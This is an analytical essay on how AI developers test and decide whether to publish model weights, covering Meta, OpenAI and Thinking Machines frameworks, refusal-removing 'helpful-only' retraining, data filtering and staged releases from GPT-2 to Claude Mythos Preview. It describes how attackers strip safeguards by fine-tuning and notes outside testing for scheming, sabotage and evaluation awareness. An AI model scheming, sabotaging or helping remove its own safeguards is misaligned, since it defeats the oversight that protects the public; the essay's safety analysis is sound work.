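Results on dangerous skills are similar. In August 2025, every model OpenAI had evaluated was well below its High level for hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which was far more skilled. In July, Meta found that Muse Spark 1.1 reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied, though not for loss of control. Meta judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model as a closed one. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3.1 Pro could exploit most of the real flaws in the company's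 own test. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Inkling and Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. The company did not claim to have the strongest model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), and promoted Inkling for how well customers could adapt it to their needs.

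Thinking Machines ran three groups of internal tests. The first tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broader range of harmful requests, including cases where the model could act through software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that resembled them, in text, images and audio and across 17 languages.

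Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and evaluation awareness. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI examined how it treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. All of this is worth testing, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the behaviour that Scale AI and Handshake AI checked, and only FAR.AI's work bears directly on how much the weights could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

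Thinking Machines sums up the four sets of results in one sentence, saying the testers found no capability that would meaningfully raise risk beyond existing open models "or, where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. Because of the "or", readers can't tell which tester reached which conclusion.

Thinking Machines also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, often called helpful-only variants, and ran them through its weapons and hacking tests. It reports that these variants gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. It presents this as a study of worst-case capabilities but describes only removing refusals, whereas OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to be better at the dangerous subjects.

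The gpt-oss results suggest that this omission might not matter much, since most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and improving browsing, and the extra hacking training did little. However, Inkling is more capable than gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines promotes it for how well it takes further training, which could help criminals as much as customers. Inkling can also read images, which gpt-oss could not. The company considered whether image input would make harmful capability easier to use, but it gave no separate result.

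The model cards include scores that the company's post leaves out, but only for refusals. On the hostile prompts in a test called FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for Claude Fable 5. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports 71.6% for the smaller model. On StrongREJECT, another refusal test, both models scored above 98%. Neither card gives a score for weapons knowledge, hacking or the helpful-only variants. Thinking Machines withheld these scores even though it considers refusals an unreliable safeguard and the models' capabilities would remain without them.

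The verdict on Inkling is still probably right. GLM 5.2, which anyone could already download, scored 82.7% to Inkling's 63.8% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and also led on software engineering and expert questions. A hacker choosing a free model in July 2026 had better options. These results are weaker evidence about biology, where a model may know more than its coding scores suggest.

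Under Meta's April 2026 framework, a model that the company is considering for open release receives training in the relevant dangerous subject during testing. Testers also typically use a version without safeguards and assess how its capabilities might be enhanced. By the time Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, it was using a framework with a new name. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) reports extra safety training, strong safeguards and a model that met the company's thresholds for release, but doesn't mention whether Meta trained a worst-case version.

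### Where a worst-case test can fall short

Testers can report only what they got a model to do, and someone misusing it may get more. A government could spend far more than the attacker OpenAI assumed. It could also return to an earlier stage of training and train the model on the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out, which Wallace and colleagues admit might achieve more than their own method did. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning, although people can also alter a model by merging it with another, removing parts of it or steering its internal activity.

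Programmers also keep improving the software that lets a model plan, use a computer and check its work, so a model may become more capable after its release even though its weights stay the same. OpenAI gave gpt-oss fairly basic tools, and Wallace and colleagues cite research in which more elaborate software helped models keep track of a task and delegate parts of it. Meta's CyberGym result for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that a change of software alone can shift a score by several points. Many of gpt-oss's failures, such as losing track of time, look like ones that better software could reduce.

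A tester may also stop too early. A half-hearted attack can make a dangerous model look harmless, and a developer that wants to publish has little reason to keep trying. Training methods meant to make safeguards hard to remove have a similar problem. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps, each step being one small adjustment of the weights. Even the best method lasts only several hundred steps when people other than its inventors attack it.

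OpenAI described the attacker's budget, listed the alternatives it tried and plotted how scores changed with more attempts, which gives readers some basis for judging its effort. It also acknowledged that its hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that some margins of error were several points wide. Thinking Machines didn't disclose how much computing power it used on its helpful-only variants or how long it trained them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found significant differences in safety practices between developers, and Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for this kind of test.

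Most outsiders can't inspect the retrained versions either, because neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines has published them. Withholding them is sensible, since publishing them would save attackers the work of retraining the models themselves. SecureBio tested OpenAI's retrained version before the weights were released, but most researchers had to wait for the public weights and retrain the model themselves. They can test their own versions on ProtocolQA, but not on the tacit-knowledge questions, which OpenAI keeps private.

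### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can instead remove the relevant documents from the training data, so that the model never learns the material and an attacker can't recover it by removing the safeguards.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the filtering of training data on knowledge related to biological threats. Its multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The resulting models knew much less about the subject and resisted thousands of steps of training meant to teach it to them, compared with several hundred steps for the best methods applied after training. Thinking Machines, which is considering filtering for its own models, notes that the filtering left unrelated skills intact.

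The filter also removed many harmless documents. Larger models may learn more from each document the filter misses, so they may need heavier filtering, but nobody yet knows how much. Casper and O'Brien are also the first two names on the later survey that assesses this work, although the survey openly discusses the work's weaknesses.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had reused a filter from GPT-4o and roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources. To see whether this had worked, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that hadn't had the same reduction. After OpenAI trained both to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had made no clear difference.

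The two findings are compatible. A model trained on half as many texts about a subject can still learn it, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove the subject altogether. Casper and colleagues suspect that whether a filter works depends on its details, but they can't compare filters properly because developers rarely disclose how much they removed. They read the research so far as showing that filtering can keep knowledge of a whole field of science out of a model, but works less well for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness.

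Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For example, Moonshot's cuts to the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered its hacking score by less than ten points. Thinking Machines thinks filtering is more promising for biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific experimental results that a model can't easily work out. It calls this a hypothesis and accepts that a model that reasons well enough might reconstruct what the filter removed.

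An attacker can also supply the knowledge that was left out of a model's training. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text that contained the answers. One existing technique stopped the model from using the text, but attackers could undo it with further training. A model that can search the web might find such a text itself. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, so a model without the relevant knowledge might search badly, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

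Even a model that resists thousands of steps of retraining may be easy for an attacker to retrain. Casper and colleagues estimate that the retraining might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right documents to train on may be harder, but they don't know how much of an obstacle that is. It would hold back a novice more than a trained biologist. But if one biologist assembled the documents, retrained the model and posted the new weights, the novice could download them.

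## How test results become a release decision

Companies' safety frameworks describe how they use test results to decide whether to publish a model's weights. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the frameworks share many elements, including a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in testing and conditions for halting development, though each company has its own approach to risk. Meta included numbers in several rules in the version of its framework it published on 7 April 2026, and by October it was using a framework with a new name.

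### Which harms Meta plans for

Meta starts with the harms it wants to prevent. Its staff, sometimes joined by outside experts, work out how an AI model might contribute to a catastrophe and describe each way as a threat scenario. In one scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find. The system does this far more cheaply or quickly than anyone could without advanced AI. Meta then lists the abilities a model would need, such as reliably exploiting flaws in large, real programs, and designs tests for them.

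Meta includes a catastrophe only if it meets four conditions. Someone must be able to trace a plausible route to it and simulate part of that route. The harm must be devastating and large in scale. It must also be immediate or impossible to put right. Finally, the catastrophe must be "net new", meaning that nobody could currently cause it at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using existing tools other than general-purpose AI.

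For example, skilled gangs already break into companies and demand ransoms, so ransom attacks are not net new, but an attack on the same scale by one unskilled person would be net new. Meta's comparison leaves out general-purpose AI, so Meta still has to plan for a harm that criminals could already cause with a rival's model. If the comparison included rivals' models, each harm would drop off Meta's list as soon as any AI model made it possible.

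### Who rates the model and who approves it

Early in development, Meta records how it plans to release a model and chooses similar models to compare it with. The release plan affects the tests, because tests of a model that people might download have to account for attackers who can retrain it.

Testers usually work with a version of the model that has no safeguards. Using their results, Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk give the model a pre-mitigation rating, a judgement of how dangerous it would be without safeguards. If the rating is high, staff add safeguards, try to defeat them, and assess the remaining danger, which Meta calls residual risk. Either executive can then approve the release, ask for more tests or demand better safeguards. Meta also makes deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval, and the director works under that officer, so the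 Chief AI Officer probably makes the final decision.

The people who rate the danger therefore also decide whether the safeguards have dealt with it. Other teams review the assessment, Meta runs a company-wide risk review before launches, and its board oversees compliance, but Meta doesn't mention a board vote on individual models. Employees can anonymously report breaches of the framework to an internal governance team and the same two executives.

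### Meta's three risk levels

| Level | When it applies | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release it |
| High | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Release it only with tested safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or release could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned form of release | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable, and release only on the same terms as a high-risk model |

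A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor in it, and "uniquely enables" the outcome if it is an essential, controlling factor. Neither definition includes a number.

The first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, had stricter consequences but a higher threshold. A high rating meant "do not release" and a critical one meant "stop", but a model reached those levels only if it would uniquely enable a scenario. Developers could easily avoid those ratings, because a model can hardly be unique if a rival offers the same help. Two equally capable models can both contribute substantially, so Meta's new wording should cover more models, but Meta can now release those models if the safeguards work.

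The softer consequences may make little difference for open weights. When Meta tests the safeguards on a model it might publish, it has to consider attackers who can retrain the model, and retraining usually defeats refusals and filters. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more durable, but the pre-mitigation tests would already reflect it. A model that still rates as high risk has few ways left to qualify for open release, so Meta's rules come close to a ban, though they never state one.

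The critical level is harder to interpret because Meta's ratings are supposed to describe the risk before safeguards, yet one way a model can be rated critical depends on whether safeguards could work in the planned form of release. A model that uniquely enabled an attack could be rated critical if its weights were to be published, but only high risk if it were to be offered through an API. Meta could then lower the rating by dropping its plan to publish the weights, which is probably what the rule should encourage.

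### The 75% rule for hacking

Meta first tests a model's hacking ability with simple puzzles, each with a single, minimally defended target and only a few steps. It gives the model ten attempts at each puzzle and calculates pass@10, the chance that at least one succeeds. If the model scores below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta rates its risk from network attacks and software flaws as moderate or lower and can skip the harder tests. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and can't release it before finishing the harder tests.

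A model can reach 75% while failing most of the time. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.75

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.25

1 − *p* = 0.25^(1/10) ≈ 0.871

*p* ≈ 0.129

A model needs a success rate of about 13% per attempt to have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. It would need a rate of 75% with a single attempt and 4.5% with thirty.

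The 13% figure is correct only if every puzzle is equally hard for the model. A model that always solved three-quarters of the puzzles and never solved the rest would have both a pass@10 and a success rate per attempt of 75%. Extra attempts raise the score most when the model has some chance on every puzzle. If attempts are independent, a model that only just triggers the rule could therefore have an average success rate per attempt anywhere from 13% to 75%.

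Muse Spark could apparently solve some Cybench puzzles almost every time and others hardly ever. It solved 65.4% of them at the first attempt but only 82.2% within thirty attempts. If the puzzles had all been equally hard, a model with that first-attempt rate would have solved practically every one in thirty independent attempts.

A low trigger makes sense because it only makes Meta run more tests, and missing a dangerous model would be a worse mistake than running unnecessary tests. Meta could skip the realistic tests for a model that scored 74% in every category, even if the model was unusually good at the long attacks that short puzzles don't measure.

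In the harder tests, the model attacks a simulated company network with standard defences or looks for serious flaws in real programs. Meta describes its standard for a high rating as "reliable and consistent success", but in its example a model can get that rating with much less. One complete network attack within ten attempts is enough if it sets off no alarm, and so is one working exploit of a critical flaw in popular software.

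Suppose Meta used ten simulated networks and gave a model ten attempts at each. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have a 63% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. Few people would call a 1% success rate reliable. An executive could therefore cite the general standard to justify releasing the model, or the example to justify holding it back.

### The marks for refusing biology questions

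Meta has no comparable number for deciding that a model's biological knowledge makes it high risk. It compares the model with human experts where possible, then judges the results together. It does give numbers for the safeguards on a high-risk model. The product has to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of BioTIER's 501 requests when people ask plainly, and at least 40% when they use typical tricks to get around its refusals.

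A product could meet these marks while giving unsafe answers to 100 of the 501 plain requests and to 300 under attack. Meta doesn't make clear whether the product must reach 40% against each trick separately or whether 40% of the requests must withstand every trick, which would be much harder. If a product withstood each of three tricks 40% of the time and the results were independent, it would withstand all three only about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

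Meta calls the marks illustrative and may raise them for a more capable model. They are only one part of the protection around a hosted product, and they are of little use for downloadable weights, because an attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Once a model can do software tasks that take a professional two hours, Meta sets similar thresholds for the model's own behaviour. These include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour. These thresholds are also lenient, and Meta says it will revise them as its methods improve.

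### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI relies more openly on judgement. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High level in one of these areas if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

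OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score the company chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

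The scores inform this decision but don't determine it. OpenAI tells the advisory group to use "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including whether the tests themselves were sound. If the model is High, staff write a second report on its safeguards, and the group recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision and the board can reverse it, but the advisory group cannot block it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without consulting them.

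By relying on judgement, OpenAI could react quickly to a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, given early test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. To count as Critical, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems without human help. If OpenAI had needed an exact count of such systems before acting, it would have had to wait.

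The advisory group may also use this freedom to conclude that a model isn't High even though its score crossed the indicative threshold, because the test was flawed. Many tests are flawed, so the group could be right, but the framework doesn't list the indicative scores, so outsiders can't tell how often the group overrules them. Meta's 75% rule is cruder, but anyone who sees the scores can check whether the company followed it.

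Publishing weights can require a new review even if OpenAI already offers the same model through its API. For a model rated High, OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that malicious users won't cause severe harm: the model reliably withholds dangerous help, the company will catch misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Once the weights are public, the company can't make the second or third argument, and retraining undermines most versions of the first. The decision to release gpt-oss therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's finding that the retrained model was below High.

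### Which version of OpenAI's framework applies

The latest published version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be version 2, dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union. Later events have made parts of the framework out of date.

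Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. After the early results on Astra, it paused work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused development over safety.

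OpenAI promised in the same August announcement to revise the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that a group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities first. Two days later, its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI does not seem to have published a revised framework before the release or in the three months since. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe.

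OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and was unusually open about the model's danger. But it had expected to update the framework before releasing a Critical model, and it released this one without doing so. Astra is a closed model, so the company can still tighten its restrictions. A developer that treated its written rules this flexibly before publishing weights could not tighten restrictions afterward.

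### When a rival releases a dangerous model first

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It reasons that such a release would increase the danger to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It can then require weaker safeguards in that area only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show that they are.

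The public admission is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can then count how often OpenAI lowers its requirements. The comparison with the rival is weak protection if the rival has published weights with no lasting safeguards, since almost any monitored service would be more protective.

An open release by OpenAI would be harder to justify under the clause. Downloaders could remove the refusals from OpenAI's model just as they could from the rival's, so OpenAI would need a more durable safeguard, such as filtered training data, to show that its release was safer. The clause seems more likely to loosen the rules for OpenAI's closed products than to let it release the weights of a High model.

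### Absolute thresholds and marginal risk

OpenAI's High level is an absolute threshold, based on what a model can help someone do even if other models can do it too. A test of marginal risk measures how much risk a release adds, given what people can already get. The two approaches give different results when a dangerous open-weight model is already available, because a second model with the same abilities would cross the absolute threshold while adding very little risk.

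The case for judging marginal risk is that a release decision should depend on what the release would change. If criminals can already download a model that is just as good at hacking, withholding another one barely slows them down and deprives honest users of it. An absolute threshold also binds only the companies that respect it. Even after one company had published a model above the threshold, careful developers would have to withhold comparable models, so anyone who wanted a strong open model would have to get it from a careless developer.

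Comparing two models is also easier than judging whether one is dangerous. Nobody knows exactly what score on a biology test means that a novice could use the model to make a weapon, but testers can see whether one model outscores another under the same conditions. If the test overstates the danger, it probably does so for both models. OpenAI used both approaches for gpt-oss, judging it below High and comparing it with other downloadable models. Thinking Machines relied mainly on comparison for Inkling, and added that defenders already had to deal with open models at least as capable.

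The "net new" condition in Meta's framework leaves existing AI models out of the baseline, but Meta also uses uplift studies, which include them. These experiments measure how much better people do at a task with the new model than a control group that can use existing AI models but not the new one. As existing models improve, the control group will do better, so a new model that gives a novice the same amount of help will appear to add less.

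### How small steps add up

When developers compare each new model only with the best open-weight model already available, small increases in risk can add up over several releases. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of hacking skill, and every developer considers a gain of up to 5 points too small to matter. Two successive releases could then raise the best score to 60, a gain that every developer would have considered too large for a single release.

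| Release | Score | Gain over the last open model | Gain over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 66 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 70 | 4 | 20 |

Every developer passes its own test, but together their releases raise the baseline by 20 points. The increase is permanent because nobody can withdraw the weights. If serious attacks became much easier at a score of 65, the fourth release would cause most of the harm, but its developer would report the same small gain as the other four. An absolute threshold of 60 would have stopped the third release.

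Random error makes the problem worse. On a test with 200 independent questions, the difference between two models that both score around 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. A real gain of 4 points would usually be indistinguishable from chance, so a developer could honestly report no significant difference. The full gain of 20 points, about four standard errors, would be easy to detect, but only if someone compared the fifth model with the one that began the series. The choice of baseline mattered in the same way for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which looked harmless compared with a DeepSeek model but not with Moonshot's previous release.

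A defender of marginal tests can reply that the later developers didn't cause the rise alone. If the fourth developer had held back, the fifth might have published a model scoring 70 anyway. This is a good reply for a developer whose model trails the best open one, since withholding it would change little. It is weaker for a leading developer, because its release sets the baseline for the next one, and delaying it by even a few months would give people time to patch their systems. If each leading developer assumes that another will publish soon, they may all release models that none would have wanted to release alone.

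Small steps also have an advantage over a sudden jump, because defenders can learn from each model before the next arrives. Five releases might do little harm if they were spread over five years and security improved just as fast, but releasing them within six months would leave hospitals and small companies much less time to catch up. Thinking Machines' approach depends on defences improving as quickly as models do, and the company accepts that it hasn't settled how to measure this.

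Thinking Machines also says that finding a model doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". For Inkling, it considered whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, its suitability for customisation or its ease of access could make existing dangerous skills easier to use. Considering these factors is sensible because a model can increase harm without scoring higher than earlier models on any test. But the company still compared the result with existing open models, so a series of models that each made those skills slightly easier to use could pass, just as a series with small gains in skill could. Thinking Machines expects to change its approach as its models get closer to the frontier, and plans to publish conditions for stopping a release.

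A fixed baseline is a more direct way to stop successive releases from loosening the standard. In biology, OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so later AI models can't make the threshold harder to reach. But once a dangerous model is freely available, a fixed rule may block releases that would add almost no risk. OpenAI's clause about rivals is meant to allow for that case, provided that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. Because this condition is applied to one adjustment at a time, several small adjustments could each meet it even if their combined effect would not.

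Developers could reduce the problem by reporting how each release compares with the best open model available that day and with an open model from a fixed date. The first comparison would show what the release adds, and the second would show how much the series of releases has added since the fixed date. The second comparison would be valid only if developers ran the older model on each new test, with the same extra training and number of attempts as the new one.

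## Releasing a model in stages, from GPT-2 to 2026

A developer unsure whether a model is safe to publish can first publish a weaker version or let a small group use the full model, then decide about wider access.

While access is limited, fewer people can misuse the model. The developer also learns how people use it, and others get time to prepare, for example by fixing software the model could attack. These aims can conflict. A few trusted partners will probably do little harm, but watching them reveals little about what criminals would do. Solaiman found no standard length for a stage and noted that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

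### The four sizes of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. It had trained four versions and published the smallest first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did over the following nine months.

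| Number of weights | Release date | What OpenAI published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | A paper and a blog post |
| 355 million | May 2019 | Sample text from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| 774 million | August 2019 | The first version of the report |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | An updated report and a better detector |

Larger versions generally produced better text, so OpenAI hoped to learn from each size before releasing the next. It also gave four universities and research centres early access to the larger models, either by sharing the models themselves or by providing a secure interface. The standard agreement required partners to report every four weeks and to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

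Such terms can make outside researchers cautious about criticising the company. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. Their first study used only the most readable outputs. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was about 75%, similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles.

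In October 2019 they repeated the study without picking the best stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories for them with each of the three larger versions, all starting from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average combined scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, were 6.07 for the smallest of the three versions, 6.72 for the middle one and 6.91 for the largest.

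The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, but Kreps and McCain expected that it would be with more readers. Nineteen readers found the largest version's stories entirely convincing, giving them top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. The researchers tested the versions one after another on a single news topic, so small differences between the averages don't mean much.

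OpenAI also studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. Its best detector was right about 95% of the time on a test with equal numbers of human texts and texts from the largest model. Its flags would be less reliable where machine-written text is rarer. Suppose a website receives 10,000 articles, of which 100 are machine-written, and the detector is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 95 of the machine-written articles and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so only about 16% of the articles it flagged would be machine-written.

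The Middlebury Institute, a partner that studies terrorism, tried something close to worst-case fine-tuning. Its researchers retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: anarchist, Marxist-Leninist, Islamist and far-right. The retrained models quickly learned to reproduce each ideology's vocabulary and arguments. A detector called Grover missed most of their output, although the researchers tested only a small sample. Grover almost never labeled human writing as machine-written, so even a few flagged posts from one group of accounts would have been grounds for suspicion. Still, Middlebury judged it unrealistic to detect fake extremist text in real time.

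### Did evidence or time decide the release?

When OpenAI released the largest model in November, it cited minimal evidence of misuse and useful applications such as completing code and correcting grammar. Its staff had watched public forums and found people discussing how to abuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone had the skills or was writing the code to do it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

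OpenAI also cited the Cornell results, writing that the largest model's small gain in credibility over the 774-million version made the company more inclined to release it. But comparing the model only with its predecessor left out most of the rise in credibility. The average score rose by 0.84 points between the 355-million version and the largest, and 0.65 points of that came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already published when Kreps and McCain ran the second survey.

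Models from other developers also weakened the case for waiting. By August, according to OpenAI, more than five other groups had replicated GPT-2. Two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that month. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to copy. By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its original plan, saying it wanted to give the community a test case of a complete staged release.

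The schedule and the copies therefore probably mattered more than the research. OpenAI published some worrying findings, including Middlebury's, and went ahead with the release. It said that examples of real misuse would affect the timing, and it might well have waited if it had discovered a large spam operation in June. But it never said how much misuse, or what score in a credibility study, would have made it withhold the largest model.

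People disagreed at the time about whether the delay had been worthwhile. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry group that included OpenAI, called it a useful experiment, according to MIT Technology Review. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown graduates, objected that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop people copying it.

OpenAI's own research gives Cohen's objection some support. Detectors trained on text from the large models worked well on text from the small ones, but detectors trained on text from the small models did worse on text from the large ones. The early releases were the small models, so anyone who had only those could train only the weaker detectors. OpenAI had partly dealt with this in May by publishing sample text from all four sizes, which let researchers start building detectors without the larger models. However, they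 couldn't retrain the larger models to see how an attacker might evade detection.

### How LLaMA leaked

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. CyberScoop reported that someone submitted a request to add the link to Meta's public page for the model's code. Meta said it would continue to share its models with researchers, according to Fortune (2023).

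In June, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of the release and what it had done to prevent abuse. Senator Josh Hawley's office summarized the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), which described Meta's vetting as apparently minimal and noted that the full model was online within days.

Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but it is hard to keep weights private once many people have them. If each recipient has a 0.2% chance of leaking the weights, through malice or a hacked computer, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is

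1 − (1 − 0.002)^*n*

The risk of a leak is about 0.8% with four recipients and about 86% with a thousand. Solaiman and colleagues had warned of this trade-off between wider access and security in 2019, when OpenAI had only four partners. Meta wanted many more researchers to study LLaMA, and giving them access made the release more useful but a leak more likely.

After a leak, the developer can't wait for the first researchers' results before widening access, because anyone can already get the weights. Stability AI had lost control of Stable Diffusion in the same way the year before. A developer can avoid much of this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers in the early stages and letting outsiders use the model there.

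### Thinking Machines' route to open weights

Thinking Machines proposes releasing a model in stages. A release can start with API access for a limited group, widen to monitored access for the general public, and eventually reach open weights. Before releasing the weights, the company can offer hosted fine-tuning through a service such as Tinker.

Early API access lets defenders look for weaknesses in their systems and patch them. Fine-tuning access lets them build their own tools. For example, the winning team in a US government contest on AI and security fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Monitored public access lets the company see patterns of misuse while it can still revoke users' access.

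Thinking Machines also wants vetted safety researchers to examine a model's internal workings before it is public. It doesn't say whether they would receive copies of the weights. If they did, the company would risk a leak, as Meta did with LLaMA.

The monitored stage has a limitation that Thinking Machines doesn't discuss. Careless people may reveal how they would misuse the model, but a careful criminal who expects the weights to be published soon has good reason to wait. Seeing little misuse during a few months on the API would therefore be weak evidence that open weights will be safe. Most of the evidence about deliberate attackers would still have to come from tests on retrained versions.

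Thinking Machines stresses that a model need not reach the last stage. At each stage, the company intends to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that seems too dangerous to publish now could become safe to publish once defences improve. The stages also have to follow one another quickly, because lessons about one model soon go out of date.

Thinking Machines skipped these stages with Inkling and released the full weights on launch day, as SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) reported. This fits the company's principle, since it had concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. The staged route therefore remains a proposal, and the difficult decisions will come with a stronger model.

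### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic has provided access to a more dangerous model in stages, but has not announced a plan to release the weights. On 7 April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of companies that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that these organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and promised a public report within 90 days.

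Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a fault in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

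The restricted stage wasn't completely secure, even though Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a few members of a private chat group had gained access on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. Anthropic could at least close the route they had used, whereas Meta couldn't recall LLaMA's weights.

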